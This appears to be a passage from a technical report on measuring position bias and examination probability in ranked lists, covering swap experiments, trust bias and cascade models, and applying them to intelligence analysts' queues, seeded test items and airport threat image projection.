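If one fixed ranker always gives the same order for a query, and every item is treated as unrelated to every other, the log never shows the same item at two ranks. Regression-based EM can still work on such a log because it assumes that items with similar features have similar relevance. For example, a moderately good match may rank first among weak results for one query and fourth among strong results for another. If the two matches have similar features, comparing their clicks is roughly like comparing clicks on one item at both ranks.

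Hager and colleagues prove when this reasoning holds for two-tower models, which companies including Airbnb and YouTube have used to correct for bias in clicks. One part of the model, the relevance tower, turns an item's features into a score. The other, the bias tower, gives each rank a score. The model adds the two and converts the sum into a click probability:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_k + r))

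where b_k is the score for rank k and r is the item's relevance score. The scores add where the position-based model multiplies probabilities, but when clicks are rare the two models nearly agree. Search companies discard the bias tower once they have trained the model. Someone studying examination would keep it and discard the relevance tower.

The same ambiguity arises here, since raising r and lowering b_k by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. Hager and colleagues show that swaps remove it if they connect the ranks, and that overlapping features can also remove it. Suppose the relevance score can change by at most L for each unit of difference in features. If an item shown at one rank and an item shown at another have features that differ by d, the ambiguity between those ranks' scores is at most 2 × L × d. This is almost zero when the items match closely, but if the matches are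 poor, the ambiguities can add up from one rank to the next.

Close matches become rarer as the number of features grows, because two items must agree on more of them. A very flexible relevance tower can give quite different scores to nearly identical items, which makes L large. Using fewer features and a simpler model reduces both problems but makes the model more likely to get relevance wrong.

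Hager and colleagues tested these results with a million simulated search sessions based on a public dataset from the Bing search engine. When the relevance tower had the right form and all the relevant features, the model recovered the true curve even though the logged order never varied. A model that gave each query-item pair its own relevance failed on that log but succeeded once some of the lists were random.

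They then made the relevance model wrong in several ways. One version assumed that relevance was a weighted sum of features when it was not. In another, the ranker used 136 features, but the model had only 100 of them. All these models produced biased curves, and the bias grew as the logged order became less random. Even completely random lists left a small error. A ranker that put the worst items first caused just as much bias, so the bias comes from any consistent link between placement and the model's mistakes.

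A relevance feature missing from the log can badly bias the estimated examination curve. Suppose an agency's ranker favours reports from a reliable source, but the log does not record the source. Among reports that look identical in the log, those at rank 1 might have a relevance of 0.5 and those at rank 2 a relevance of 0.3. If analysts always examine rank 1 and examine rank 2 in 70% of list views, the click rates are 0.5 and 0.21. The model cannot adjust for the source, so it attributes the whole difference to rank and estimates θ_2 at 0.42 instead of 0.7, which makes the curve too steep.

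An agency can reduce this danger by saving every input its ranker used, including any hand-written rules. Information the ranker never had is less of a threat because it could not have influenced placement directly. But the model may still combine the saved inputs incorrectly, and the agency would have difficulty detecting this. Hager and colleagues recommend checking whether errors in predicted clicks are related to placement. This can reveal some mistakes, but if the estimated curve includes the effect of relevance, the errors may show no relation to placement. In the example with the missing source, the biased model predicts the average click rate at both ranks perfectly.

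They also tried weighting each observation by one over the probability of showing that item at that rank, much as intervention harvesting does. This removed the extra bias from placement whenever the log contained some random lists, but the error from the wrong relevance model remained. When the order never varied, the weighting had no effect, because each item had zero probability of appearing at any other rank.

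### Relevance scores from a language model

The Viator study replaces the fitted relevance model with a judge that has never been trained on the site's clicks. For 8,439 searches logged between March and May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to score each result's relevance from 0 to 100. They then compared results that had the same score but appeared at different positions. For a given score s, the estimate is

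θ_k / θ_1 = (click rate at position k for items with score s) / (click rate at position 1 for items with score s)

They averaged this ratio over all the scores. An agency might like the idea because a language model can read a whole report and nobody has to change the queue.

The method assumes that, among items with the same score, relevance is unrelated to position. This requires the score to capture nearly all the relevance information the production ranker uses. Otherwise the ranker will place the more relevant of two equally scored items higher, and the estimate will again be too steep. The Viator researchers acknowledge this and therefore don't use a simple count of matching words as the score.

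The researchers' evidence for the assumption is indirect. They split the results into three groups by score, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100, and found almost identical curves in all three. If the ranker's extra information had mattered much more in one group than in another, the curves would probably have differed. But the curves would still coincide if the assumption failed equally in every group. For example, if items at position 5 were only 60% as relevant as those at position 1 in each group, all three curves would be 40% too low at that position. The researchers did not compare the curve with estimates from swaps or any other randomized benchmark, though they were planning live experiments to test a ranker trained with it.

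There is some reason to doubt that the language model had enough information. It scored 27.44% below the production ranker on a standard measure of how near the top a ranker places booked items. The researchers attribute most of this gap to position bias in the bookings. When they weighted each search by the rank of the booked item, the language model scored 0.81% above the production ranker. But that weighting counts the production ranker's worst failures most heavily, so it would favour almost any alternative that makes different mistakes. Part of the original gap may be due to information that only the production ranker had.

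A more capable language model might judge the text better, but it still could not use information missing from its input. In an agency, that information might include a source's record, what analysts opened last week, or a rule that promotes certain subjects. Adding this information would make the assumption more plausible, but the agency would still need a swap experiment to test it.

### Other recent attempts

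Recent work has mostly improved what rankers learn from clicks, without testing the examination curve on real users. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* fits a separate EM curve for each group of similar users. In simulations, its ranker outperformed the alternatives even with these estimated curves, but this test also measured only ranking quality.

*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2026) corrects for position bias without using examination probabilities. The method predicts each item's rank from its features, then uses the difference between the actual and predicted rank to correct a model of clicks. It improved rankings on public and industrial datasets, but it produces no curve of examination probability by rank to compare with estimates from swap experiments.

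Islam and colleagues' reasoning is still useful for estimating the curve of examination probability by rank. They point out that removing the predictable part of rank is not enough, because what remains contains no variation that is independent of the reasons people click. They look for that variation in the ranker's errors, which may be larger for some items, such as new ones or those returned for rare queries. Whether the errors provide it depends on statistical assumptions about the ranker. Random swaps provide it by design, and a small number of them would also show how wrong a curve fitted to the ordinary log was.

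## When the position effect is not only examination

Randomized experiments measure how rank affects clicks. This effect reflects examination alone only if the position-based model holds. The model fails if rank also changes how people judge an item, or if something besides rank affects how far they read.

One response is to stop estimating examination. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning to Rank using Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, treat rank much as medical researchers treat a drug. For an item with features x, they estimate how many clicks it gains from being first:

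τ_k(x) = P(click at rank 1, given x) − P(click at rank k, given x)

Adding this difference, τ_k, to the item's click rate at rank k predicts its click rate at the top without a theory of why the two differ. In simulated first-rank swaps, the method worked well when queries were rare and clicks sparse. It suits a music service such as Pandora, where Tian and colleagues work, because the service only needs to train a ranker. An intelligence agency also wants to know whether anyone looked at a report, which τ_k doesn't measure.

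### Trust bias

Trust bias, the tendency to judge high-ranked items more favourably, could explain why the Cornell students clicked the first result far more than the second after looking at both almost equally often. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, express this as a formula:

P(click) = θ_k × [a_k · γ + b_k · (1 − γ)]

Here γ is the chance that the item is relevant, whereas in earlier sections it was the chance of a click after examination. After examining an item at rank k, a person clicks it with probability a_k if it is relevant and b_k if it is not. The position-based model is the special case in which a_k is 1 and b_k is 0 at every rank. If a_k and b_k are constant across ranks, the bracket is too, so it cancels when the experimenter divides one click rate by another, and mistaken clicks do not bias the estimate of examination.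 They can bias it if a_k or b_k changes with rank.

Suppose that people always examine both of the first two ranks and always click a relevant item. They also click an irrelevant item 30% of the time at rank 1 and 10% of the time at rank 2. The ratio that a swap experiment finds then depends on the items it swaps:

| Chance that the item is relevant, γ | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 2 | Ratio |
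|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Examination is the same at both ranks in every row. An experimenter who swapped mostly poor items would conclude that half of the readers never reach rank 2, and more data would make that wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. Under trust bias, the relative examination probability is also no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the absolute one, as it was in the first section. Here the estimate is 0.51, but the true probability is 1.

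The error matters for an agency because most items in a queue are routine, but the ones it fears missing are not. If one item in ten is relevant, the agency measures 0.51 and concludes that about half of the warnings at rank 2 go unread, even though analysts in the example open all of them. The opposite error is also possible. If analysts examine a genuine warning and dismiss it because it ranks low, a_k falls with rank, and the agency loses warnings that its analysts looked at. Hiding the rank might prevent those losses, but shortening the queue would not.

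#### Evidence from Google

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the formula to two weeks of logs from May 2018, with millions of searches each from ordinary Gmail users, especially active Gmail users, and Google Drive users. It predicted clicks better than the position-based model in all three groups. The estimates of a_k barely changed over the first five ranks, so people seldom passed over a relevant item once they had examined it. The estimates of b_k were much higher at the top and fell most steeply in Google Drive. Because the formula includes trust as a cause of part of the fall in clicks, it gave higher examination probabilities at the lower ranks than the position-based model did.

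These numbers come from expectation-maximization on ordinary logs. Agarwal and colleagues note that randomization cannot estimate the parameters of their model. This follows from the formula, which multiplies out to θ_k · a_k · γ + θ_k · b_k · (1 − γ), so θ_k appears only multiplied by a_k or b_k. If θ_2 is 1, a_2 is 0.5 and b_2 is 0.05, every item gets the same number of clicks at rank 2 as if θ_2 were 0.5, a_2 were 1 and b_2 were 0.1. Everyone looks at the item in the first case and only half do in the second, but no click data of any kind can separate the two. The division between examination and trust in the Google estimates must therefore depend partly on the method's starting guesses.

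An experimenter who knows which items are relevant, for instance from expert grades, can measure the product θ_k · a_k directly by randomly placing relevant items at rank k and recording their click rate. Since a_k cannot exceed 1, this rate is a lower bound on the examination probability θ_k. If analysts open 30% of the known relevant reports at rank 5, they examine that rank at least 30% of the time.

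Agarwal and colleagues also tested rankers on live Gmail traffic, with about 100 million queries for each. The ranker trained with the trust-bias correction raised the share of queries with a click by a statistically significant 0.33% over one trained with a curve from adjacent swaps. A ranker trained with a position-based curve from ordinary logs gained 0.26% over the same baseline, but this gain was not significant. The difference between the two gains is too small to show that modelling trust was responsible for the improvement. The swap curve had a negligible margin of error, so a shortage of data does not explain its weaker result.

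Thumbtack's evidence is also ambiguous. Contacts fell faster down the ranking than estimated quality did, even among professionals the customer had scrolled into view. Trust could explain this, but customers may not have considered everyone they scrolled past, and the company's quality estimate may have missed things that customers could see and that raised a professional's rank. Demsyn-Jones accepted the risk of trust bias and built a ranker on the position-based model. In later tests, a ranker that modelled trust did not displace the earlier one.

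### Reading from the top and stopping

The position-based model also assumes that the chance of examining rank 5 is the same whatever stands at ranks 1 to 4. In the cascade model, a person reads from the top, considers each result in turn, and leaves on finding a good one. If γ_i is the chance that the item at rank i satisfies the reader, then

P(examine rank k) = (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_{k−1})

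Rank enters the formula only as the number of items above. Under this formula, a user would read a list of useless items to the end.

The main experimental support comes from *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008). Craswell and Taylor altered the order of results on a major search engine, recorded how clicks changed, and tested four explanations along with a simple statistical model. Two of the simpler explanations, that some users click the first result indiscriminately and that attention decays steadily with rank, did not fit the data well. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks, though they do not extend that claim to lower ranks.

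The cascade model, taken literally, does not fit customer behavior at Thumbtack. Some visitors left without contacting anyone or reaching the end of the list, and a notable minority contacted several professionals. Customers who contacted exactly two people from the same list contacted the lower-ranked one first about 30% of the time. Among customers who scrolled a long way, contacts fell sharply towards the bottom, whereas they should rise under the model, which implies that the last professional a customer views is the one they choose.

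Some of these objections do not apply to less rigid versions. In the dynamic Bayesian network model, a person can click several items and stops only when one of them satisfies. In the user browsing model, people skip some results and become more likely to give up as good results get further apart. Both models come from researchers at Yahoo and assume that people move only down the list, which was not true of some Thumbtack customers. Even so, what people find near the top probably affects how far they read, and a curve that depends only on rank omits this effect.

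Under sequential reading, an examination curve is an average over the lists that people saw, so it can hide large differences between lists. In the five-rank example, if people stop at their first click, 17% reach rank 5. That share would fall to 6% if the first four items each had a relevance of 0.5, and rise to 66% if each had a relevance of 0.1. Analysts do not stop work after one good report, but pursuing it takes time, and their shifts are limited. An agency is therefore most likely to miss the fifth item when the four above it are important, perhaps during a crisis, and an average curve would understate that danger.

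The curve also changes when the ranker does. In *Estimating Clickthrough Bias in the Cascade Model*, Chandar and Carterette (2018) simulated people who were more likely to stop after a highly relevant result, and found that fewer of them reached the lower ranks when the ranker was good. If an agency improved its ranker but kept using the old curve, it would overestimate how far its analysts read.

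Chandar and Carterette then sent 1% of the simulated traffic to a randomization experiment and used the results to judge ten rankers from old logs. A correction based on rank alone, using probabilities estimated from swaps, could not put the rankers in the right order, and past a certain point more data stopped helping. A correction that also accounted for the relevance of the items above gave an order that correlated at 0.95 with the true one. It did equally well when the simulated users' attention depended on rank alone.

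This correction relied on shuffling the whole list so that each rank appeared beneath many combinations of items. Chandar and Carterette acknowledge that full shuffles risk driving users away, and they leave less disruptive designs and tests on real users to later work. The correction also requires knowing how relevant the items above each rank were, which was easy in the simulation because it assigned the relevance values.

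### One curve for many readers

Even if each person's examination depends only on rank, the examination curve may differ between people and tasks, and a swap experiment then measures a mixture of curves. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* describes the result as the average examination at one rank divided by the average at another. This is exact if relevance is the same in every context. Otherwise, contexts with more relevant items produce more clicks and get more weight in the averages.

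Suppose half of an agency's list views are searches for a known report, where analysts examine rank 5 only 10% of the time, and half are general monitoring, where they examine it 50% of the time. They always examine rank 1. The plain average at rank 5 is 30%. But if the swapped items have a mean relevance of 0.5 in the searches and 0.1 in the monitoring, the experiment gives

(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17

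The estimate mostly reflects the searches because most of the clicks come from them. Monitoring, where an unexpected warning is more likely to turn up, hardly affects the estimate.

This imbalance can be large, as it was on the arXiv search engine. Between May and December 2018, its operators ran first-rank swaps on about 61,100 queries. They called a query complex if it contained logical operators such as AND or OR, and simple otherwise. Complex queries made up 40% of the queries but drew 68% of the clicks. The two kinds had substantially different curves, and people with simple queries read further down. A pooled curve would therefore describe complex queries better, even though most queries were simple. The authors suggest that people often use complex queries to look something up, and try another query if the first few results don't match.

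An extension of the AllPairs method lets the curve vary with context. It uses a neural network that takes a description of the query and returns an examination probability for each rank. Trained on harvested clicks, the network closely reproduced both curves from the swaps. In simulations where examination varied with context, a single curve had an average error of 48%, compared with 17% for the contextual one.

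*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* shows that the average curve fails to correct clicks properly when people differ both in how they read and in which queries they issue. If people read differently but all issue the same mixture of queries, the average curve still works, because every query has the same mixture of readers. In the paper's example, only one person issues a particular query. That person examines the second result half the time, while the average user examines it 40% of the time. Weighting the person's clicks by 1/0.4 instead of 1/0.5 makes the second result look 25% more relevant than it is.

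An analyst may cover a region or a subject for years, receive reports that nobody else does, and read them in their own way. Suppose one analyst always reads all five items in a queue and another always reads only the first. The average examination probability at rank 5 is then 0.5, and the agency could not tell from this average that the second analyst never reads the item at that rank.

But separate curves for each person are hard to estimate. The same paper fitted them to logs from 5,168 users of a commercial search engine and sorted the curves into ten groups. Users in some groups looked mainly at the first result, those in others read well down the page, and those in a few seemed to prefer ranks 2 and 4. The logs held about 58 searches per person, and the estimates came from expectation-maximization without randomization. With so little data on each person, some of the odder patterns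 may be noise that only looks like a habit because of the grouping.

#### Working with a curve that is wrong

Knyazev and colleagues use a method called the generalized position-based model to predict a new ranker's clicks with a doubtful examination curve. Despite its name, the method doesn't describe how people read.

Suppose the new ranker would put an item third. The old ranker showed it 90 times at rank 1, where it drew 45 clicks, and 10 times at rank 3, where it drew 3. One could use only the showings at rank 3, which predict a click rate of 0.30. This needs no examination curve but rests on three clicks. Or one could use all 100 showings and an estimate that people examine rank 3 half as often as rank 1, which gives

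0.5 × (45 + 3) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.25

This uses far more data but is wrong if the 0.5 is wrong. The generalized model gives each logged rank its own weight, so its prediction can fall anywhere between the two. Its weights minimize an estimate of the total error, which combines chance error with the likely error in the curve.

Knyazev and colleagues tested their method on simulated clicks, including a case in which each item had its own examination curve because some titles stood out more than others. The average curve was unchanged but no longer described how people examined any particular item. Their method stayed accurate, while the accuracy of the standard position-based method varied widely with the curve it used. The standard method did best with a curve that overstated the average, probably because the items with eye-catching titles also tended to be relevant and to rank high.

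An agency could use this method to compare two ways of ordering a queue without first determining how its analysts read the queue, but it would still not know how many items they never looked at.

### Checks an experimenter can run

A randomized experiment can test the position-based model's predictions. The four checks below include the results for three kinds of reader in the five-rank example. The first kind follows the position-based model. The second examines every rank and always clicks relevant items, but also clicks irrelevant items 30% of the time at rank 1 and 10% elsewhere. The third reads from the top and stops at the first click.

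| Check | Position-based model | Trust bias at rank 1 | Stops at first click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for rank 3: direct swap with rank 1, then chained adjacent swaps | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.42, 0.37 |
| Swap of ranks 1 and 2: ratio for the better item, then for the weaker | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.79 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| Click rate on the unmoved item at rank 2: before, then after ranks 1 and 5 swap | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.20, 0.36 |
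| Estimate for rank 2: shuffle of all five, then adjacent swap | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.56 |

Comparing direct and chained ratios is the easiest check to add to a programme of adjacent swaps, because it needs only one more kind of swap. At Thumbtack, Demsyn-Jones assumed that the ratios could be multiplied, and a few direct swaps of ranks 1 and 3 would have tested this. A gap between the two estimates shows that the model is wrong but not why, because trust bias and early stopping both make the direct estimate higher than the chained one. The gap may also be small. In the example, it is only about 3% under trust bias, which would take a great deal of data to detect.

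Splitting by quality works better if the items differ widely. The experimenter groups the swapped items by the score the ranker gave them before anyone saw them, and calculates a separate curve for each group. Clicks can't be used for the grouping because they are the outcome. All the curves coincide under the position-based model, but under trust bias the curve for poor items is steeper. In the earlier table, for example, the ratio is 0.51 for items that are rarely relevant and 0.98 for items that nearly always are. Yahoo's shuffled news results provide a check of this kind. Their four curves are almost parallel, which is evidence against strong trust bias there, provided that the ranker's first and fourth choices differed in relevance.

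Clicks on the items that did not move are also informative. When the software swaps ranks 1 and 5, the item at rank 2 stays in place but has a weaker item above it. Neither the position-based model nor trust bias predicts any change in its clicks. If people stop when satisfied, its clicks rise, and in the example they nearly double. This check needs no extra data, because any swap involving rank 1 already provides it. Past results are mixed. At Yahoo, a good result reduced clicks on the one below it, as the cascade model predicts, but on arXiv a bad result slightly reduced them.

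Comparing a RandTop-n shuffle with adjacent swaps can separate trust bias from early stopping. The shuffle brings weaker items into the first two ranks, which makes the estimated curve steeper at rank 2 if trust bias is the cause. If the cause is early stopping, more people keep reading after a weaker item, so the curve is flatter. It is also flatter if people notice the disorder and search harder.

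At Google the two curves nearly coincided, which fits poorly with the later finding of trust bias in the same services. The email test is weak evidence because it shuffled only three results, and in the example, trust bias would separate the estimates for rank 2 by only about 3% with a shuffle that small. The file storage test shuffled five, which raises the gap to about 12%, and Google Drive is where the estimated trust bias was strongest. Perhaps trust bias is weaker than those estimates suggest, or trust bias and early stopping may both have been present and roughly cancelled out. An experimenter who finds that the shuffle and the swaps agree should therefore also look at the unmoved items, where trust bias cannot hide early stopping.

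## What to record in an analyst's queue in place of a click

Swap and shuffle experiments must count some outcome at each rank. Search companies count clicks, which are often the last action they can observe a user take on a result. But an analyst who opens a report may close it at once or spend an hour following it up, so an agency can count several other outcomes. Which is best depends on how its queue works.

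### Machine-ordered queues in intelligence work

Public sources describe these queues only in outline. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "information prioritization" for systems that direct analysts to useful material and let them skip the rest. It models these systems' errors mathematically and shows that a system's value depends on how people use it as well as on its accuracy. For example, correctly ranking a modestly useful item 40th doesn't help if the agency has no one to read that far.

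*AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), from CETaS, a British security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, includes a warning that assessment staff could be overwhelmed by data and miss emerging risks. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* describes another CETaS report, which found that machine learning could help analysts triage and prioritise information. CREST, another British security research centre, has published a prototype that learns from analysts' judgements of some intelligence reports and predicts the relevance of reports they have not seen.

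The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a collaboration between the National Security Agency and North Carolina State University, sponsors similar work. WPI's *Computer Science Professor Lane Harrison to Join 11-school Research Collaboration* lists content triage and recommender systems for intelligence work among the laboratory's projects. Software must first transcribe intercepted speech, and it often garbles the names and numbers that make a transcript searchable. NC State's *AI Research for National Security* reports that a team at the laboratory's 2026 summer conference raised the success rate from 68% to 80% by combining several models and supplying context. A ranker given a garbled transcript could easily place an important call far down the queue. The laboratory also works on video, but there is less public material on imagery.

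A brief search of public sources found no measurement of how intelligence analysts' attention falls with rank. In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) discusses position bias in systems that recommend reports to analysts, and expects the corrections developed in other fields to be adequate, based on experience with other kinds of user. Stray also describes how the bias could spread. If one analyst's clicks raise a report in colleagues' lists, a whole community may read the same report, and may then ask for more intelligence to be collected on its subject.

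The nearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where large organisations can receive 232 incidents a day and leave about half of them unresolved. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the ranker that orders these incidents for customers of Microsoft Defender, a security product. They compared its top ten incidents with the top ten from a simple ordering by severity, and counted how often analysts viewed the details of the underlying alerts. The two top tens agreed on 79.6% of places. Where they differed, analysts were 56.3% more likely to view alert details for the ranker's choices than for those of the severity ordering.

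But the analysts were working from the ranker's order, so its choices appeared near the top of the screen and the alternatives lower down. If analysts examined the lower positions 64% as often as the top ten, position alone would explain the whole difference. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that display position affects their figures and do not claim a causal effect. Even a very large log from a real analysts' queue therefore has the problem that swaps were designed to solve.

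### From opening an item to citing it

Opening an item is the closest equivalent of a click. It shows that the analyst reached the item and found its title or summary interesting, but an analyst who leaves an item unopened may have examined and rejected it or never examined it. The agency can reduce this ambiguity by also recording which items appeared on the screen. Analysts cannot examine an item that never appeared, and they seldom open one without examining it. If the fifth item appears on the screen in 60% of list views and analysts open it in 10%, its examination probability lies between 10% and 60%. This range is wide, but it bounds the absolute probability, which swaps alone cannot provide.

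Time spent on an item is a better indicator of how closely an analyst examined it. It can mislead in both directions, because an expert may recognise an important report in seconds, while a badly translated one may take twenty minutes and turn out to be worthless. An analyst may also leave a document open and go to lunch. Software can stop timing after a few minutes without activity, but this also undercounts the time of people who read slowly or stop to think.

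Further lookups, such as searches for a name in other databases, are better evidence that the analyst took an item seriously, but their number depends heavily on the item. In the Microsoft data, incidents that only the ranker put in the top ten drew 262% more views of alert details than those that only sorting by severity put there. Analysts were 56.3% more likely to look into the ranker's incidents at all, so each one they looked into drew about 2.3 times as many views. That may reflect deeper investigation, but the ranker also gives higher positions to incidents with many distinct warning signs, which probably contain more alerts to click through. Recording whether an analyst made any lookup is safer than counting lookups, though a self-contained report may need none.

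Escalation means sending an item to a superior or another team. It records a judgement that the item matters, which is close to what an agency wants to know. But escalation is rare, and it depends on each analyst's threshold and on trust bias.

A document's use in a finished report is the strongest sign of its value, but also the slowest to arrive. The report may appear months later and cite only three of the dozen sources it draws on. Software could look for matching text instead of citations. Brooks, Khoo and colleagues (2006) tried a related idea in *Measuring the Utility of Gaze Detection for Task Modeling*, where they treated a document's similarity to an analyst's short written report as a sign that the document was relevant. But a document can resemble a report even if the report's author never opened the document, so matching text cannot show that anyone read it.

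Recording more than one of these outcomes helps, because rank may affect them differently. Suppose a swap experiment finds that analysts open 60% of items at rank 1 and 30% of equally good items at rank 5, and that they escalate 6% of items at rank 1 and 1.5% at rank 5. Openings fall by half and escalations by three quarters, so rank also affects what happens after an item is opened, perhaps because analysts read lower-ranked items more hastily.

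Both figures must be rates per list view. Escalations per opened item would compare groups that were not randomly assigned. Low in the list, analysts may open only the items with the most alarming titles, which deserve escalation more often. The rate per opened item could then stay level even if analysts were reading less carefully. The flat booking rate per click on Expedia could hide a similar effect.

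### Queues in which every item must be closed

Some queues require analysts to open every item and mark it as dealt with. The opening rate is then 100% at every rank, so a swap experiment that counted openings would show equal scrutiny across ranks. But the time analysts spend on each item, or the accuracy of their decisions, may still fall with rank.

The time analysts spend on an item is easy to record but hard to interpret. If they spend six minutes on items at rank 1 and two minutes on similar items at rank 40, they may have become careless or warmed up. The agency can tell the difference only by measuring accuracy, and for that it must know which items were important.

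It must also count false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible results of such a decision: the person can flag or pass a dangerous item, and flag or pass a harmless one. Suppose analysts flag 80% of important items and 20% of unimportant ones at rank 1, and 66% and 10% at rank 40. They miss more at rank 40, but they also raise half as many false alarms. Signal detection theory measures how well a person tells the two kinds apart with

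d′ = z(share of important items flagged) − z(share of unimportant items flagged)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is about 1.7 at both ranks, so analysts are discriminating as well as before and have only become more reluctant to flag anything. Had they still flagged 20% of the unimportant items at rank 40, d′ would have fallen to about 1.3, which would suggest a less careful look. New guidance on when to flag an item might cure the reluctance but would do little for careless reading.

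Fatigue complicates this further. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of airport X-ray screeners under heavy workload, whose detection rate began to drop after ten minutes, first by 2% and then faster as the shift went on. An analyst who works from the top down reaches rank 40 late in the shift, when they are more tired. A swap experiment measures the combined effect of rank and fatigue, which is the right quantity for estimating how much analysts miss. To find out whether breaks would help, the agency could have some shifts start partway down a routine queue. If accuracy at rank 20 recovers when analysts begin there, fatigue probably caused the drop.

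### What the log must hold

A search page stays still while a person reads it, but an analyst's queue may not. Microsoft's ranker re-scores an incident whenever new evidence arrives, typically within five seconds, and in many queues an item disappears as soon as a colleague claims it. For each list view, the log should contain:

- the order on the analyst's screen, including any sorting or filtering, with the time of each change;
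- the production order, and the probability of each random move;
- the scores, labels and explanations beside each item;
- which items were visible, and when the analyst opened and left each one;
- who claimed each item, and who saw it before and afterwards.

The order on the screen is the most important thing to record. Suppose an analyst works through forty items from the top, and each item disappears from the queue once claimed. A log of each item's rank when it was opened would show forty openings at rank 1 and none below, as if nobody reads past the top. A log of only the ranks at the start of the shift would show one opening at each of the forty ranks, as if rank made no difference.

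Dividing by exposure gives a more useful figure:

opening rate at rank k = openings at rank k / total time that items stood at rank k while an analyst was at work

This shows how strongly a place in the list attracts attention at any moment. An agency that fears missing a warning also needs to know whether somebody opened the item in time. To find out, the experimenter should randomly vary where an item enters the queue, then record how long it waits and whether anyone opens it before it goes stale. As with the items on eBay, movements after entry are not random, because an incident that a second alert pushes up the queue has also become more urgent.

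Analysts can also re-sort the list. Freitas and colleagues reconstructed the order on the screen from records of when people opened and sorted the queue. In 354,403 sessions, users kept the ranker's order 97.4% of the time, so ignoring manual sorting would have caused little error in that data. They excluded sessions in which a person stayed for less than ten seconds and did nothing. That is reasonable for a study of sorting, but an agency measuring examination should keep those sessions, because excluding them would overstate θ_1.

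Scores shown beside the items can spoil a swap. Microsoft's queue displays a priority score of up to 100 with the main reasons for it. If the software swaps two items but leaves a 95 visible below a 60, the analyst can see that something is wrong and can still tell which item the software scored higher. The experiment measures the effect of rank only under the display the agency chooses, with scores either hidden or visible.

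The log should track each item across analysts, because one analyst may examine an item that another skips. If two analysts each have a 30% chance of examining rank 5, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them examines it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If both stop at the same place because they see the same order on the same busy night, the chance stays at 30%. Individual analysts' examination curves can't distinguish these cases because they show 30% at rank 5 in both.

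### Seeded items

A seeded item is a test item with a known correct answer. If the software places seeded items at random ranks, the share that analysts report at each rank is the chance of detection:

P(detected at rank k) = θ_k × r_k

where r_k is the chance that an analyst who examines the item recognises its importance. In the five-rank example, if analysts recognise 80% of the warnings they examine, they detect 80% of the seeded items at rank 1 and 24% at rank 5. Nothing has to be divided by the result at rank 1, so the agency gets an absolute figure. It would expect to miss 76 of every 100 such warnings at rank 5.

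Recording which items analysts open also helps to explain why they missed a seeded item. If an analyst opened the item and closed it as routine, they failed to recognize it. If nobody opened it, the cause is less certain, because the analyst may have overlooked it or dismissed it on its title alone.

Seeded items must be placed at random ranks, because the ranker would put the obvious ones on top and detection would then seem to fall too steeply with rank. The items are also difficult to choose. If a real warning is at rank 40, the ranker underrated it, probably because it looked dull. A seeded report that mentions a bomb in its first line would stand out at that rank and make analysts seem to catch real warnings more often than they do. Genuine past warnings that the ranker had scored low would be better test material, provided the analysts had not seen them.

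#### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airports have used seeded items for years. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, usually into 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. TIP is a precedent for seeding, but it provides no evidence about the effect of rank because bags arrive in no order of priority.

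In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people, as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. As detection rates rose, screeners became harder to tell apart, and by the last six months the same reliability required 189 images. An agency measuring the effect of rank could pool its analysts' results, so it would not need 100 seeded items per analyst.

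They also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had nearly 50% higher odds of passing these tests. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, than of the inserted ones. So TIP scores are useful for comparing people or periods, but they exaggerate how much screeners catch. If the same held for an agency, seeded items could show the shape of the decline with rank but would understate the number of missed warnings at every rank.

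Unrealistic images are one likely reason for the gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system had projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for bags, which suggests that choosing backgrounds carefully solves much of the problem.

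Familiarity may be another. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images each, showing every object from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from skill rather than from recognising old images. Written reports are probably easier to remember than X-rays, so an agency might be able to use each report only once per analyst.

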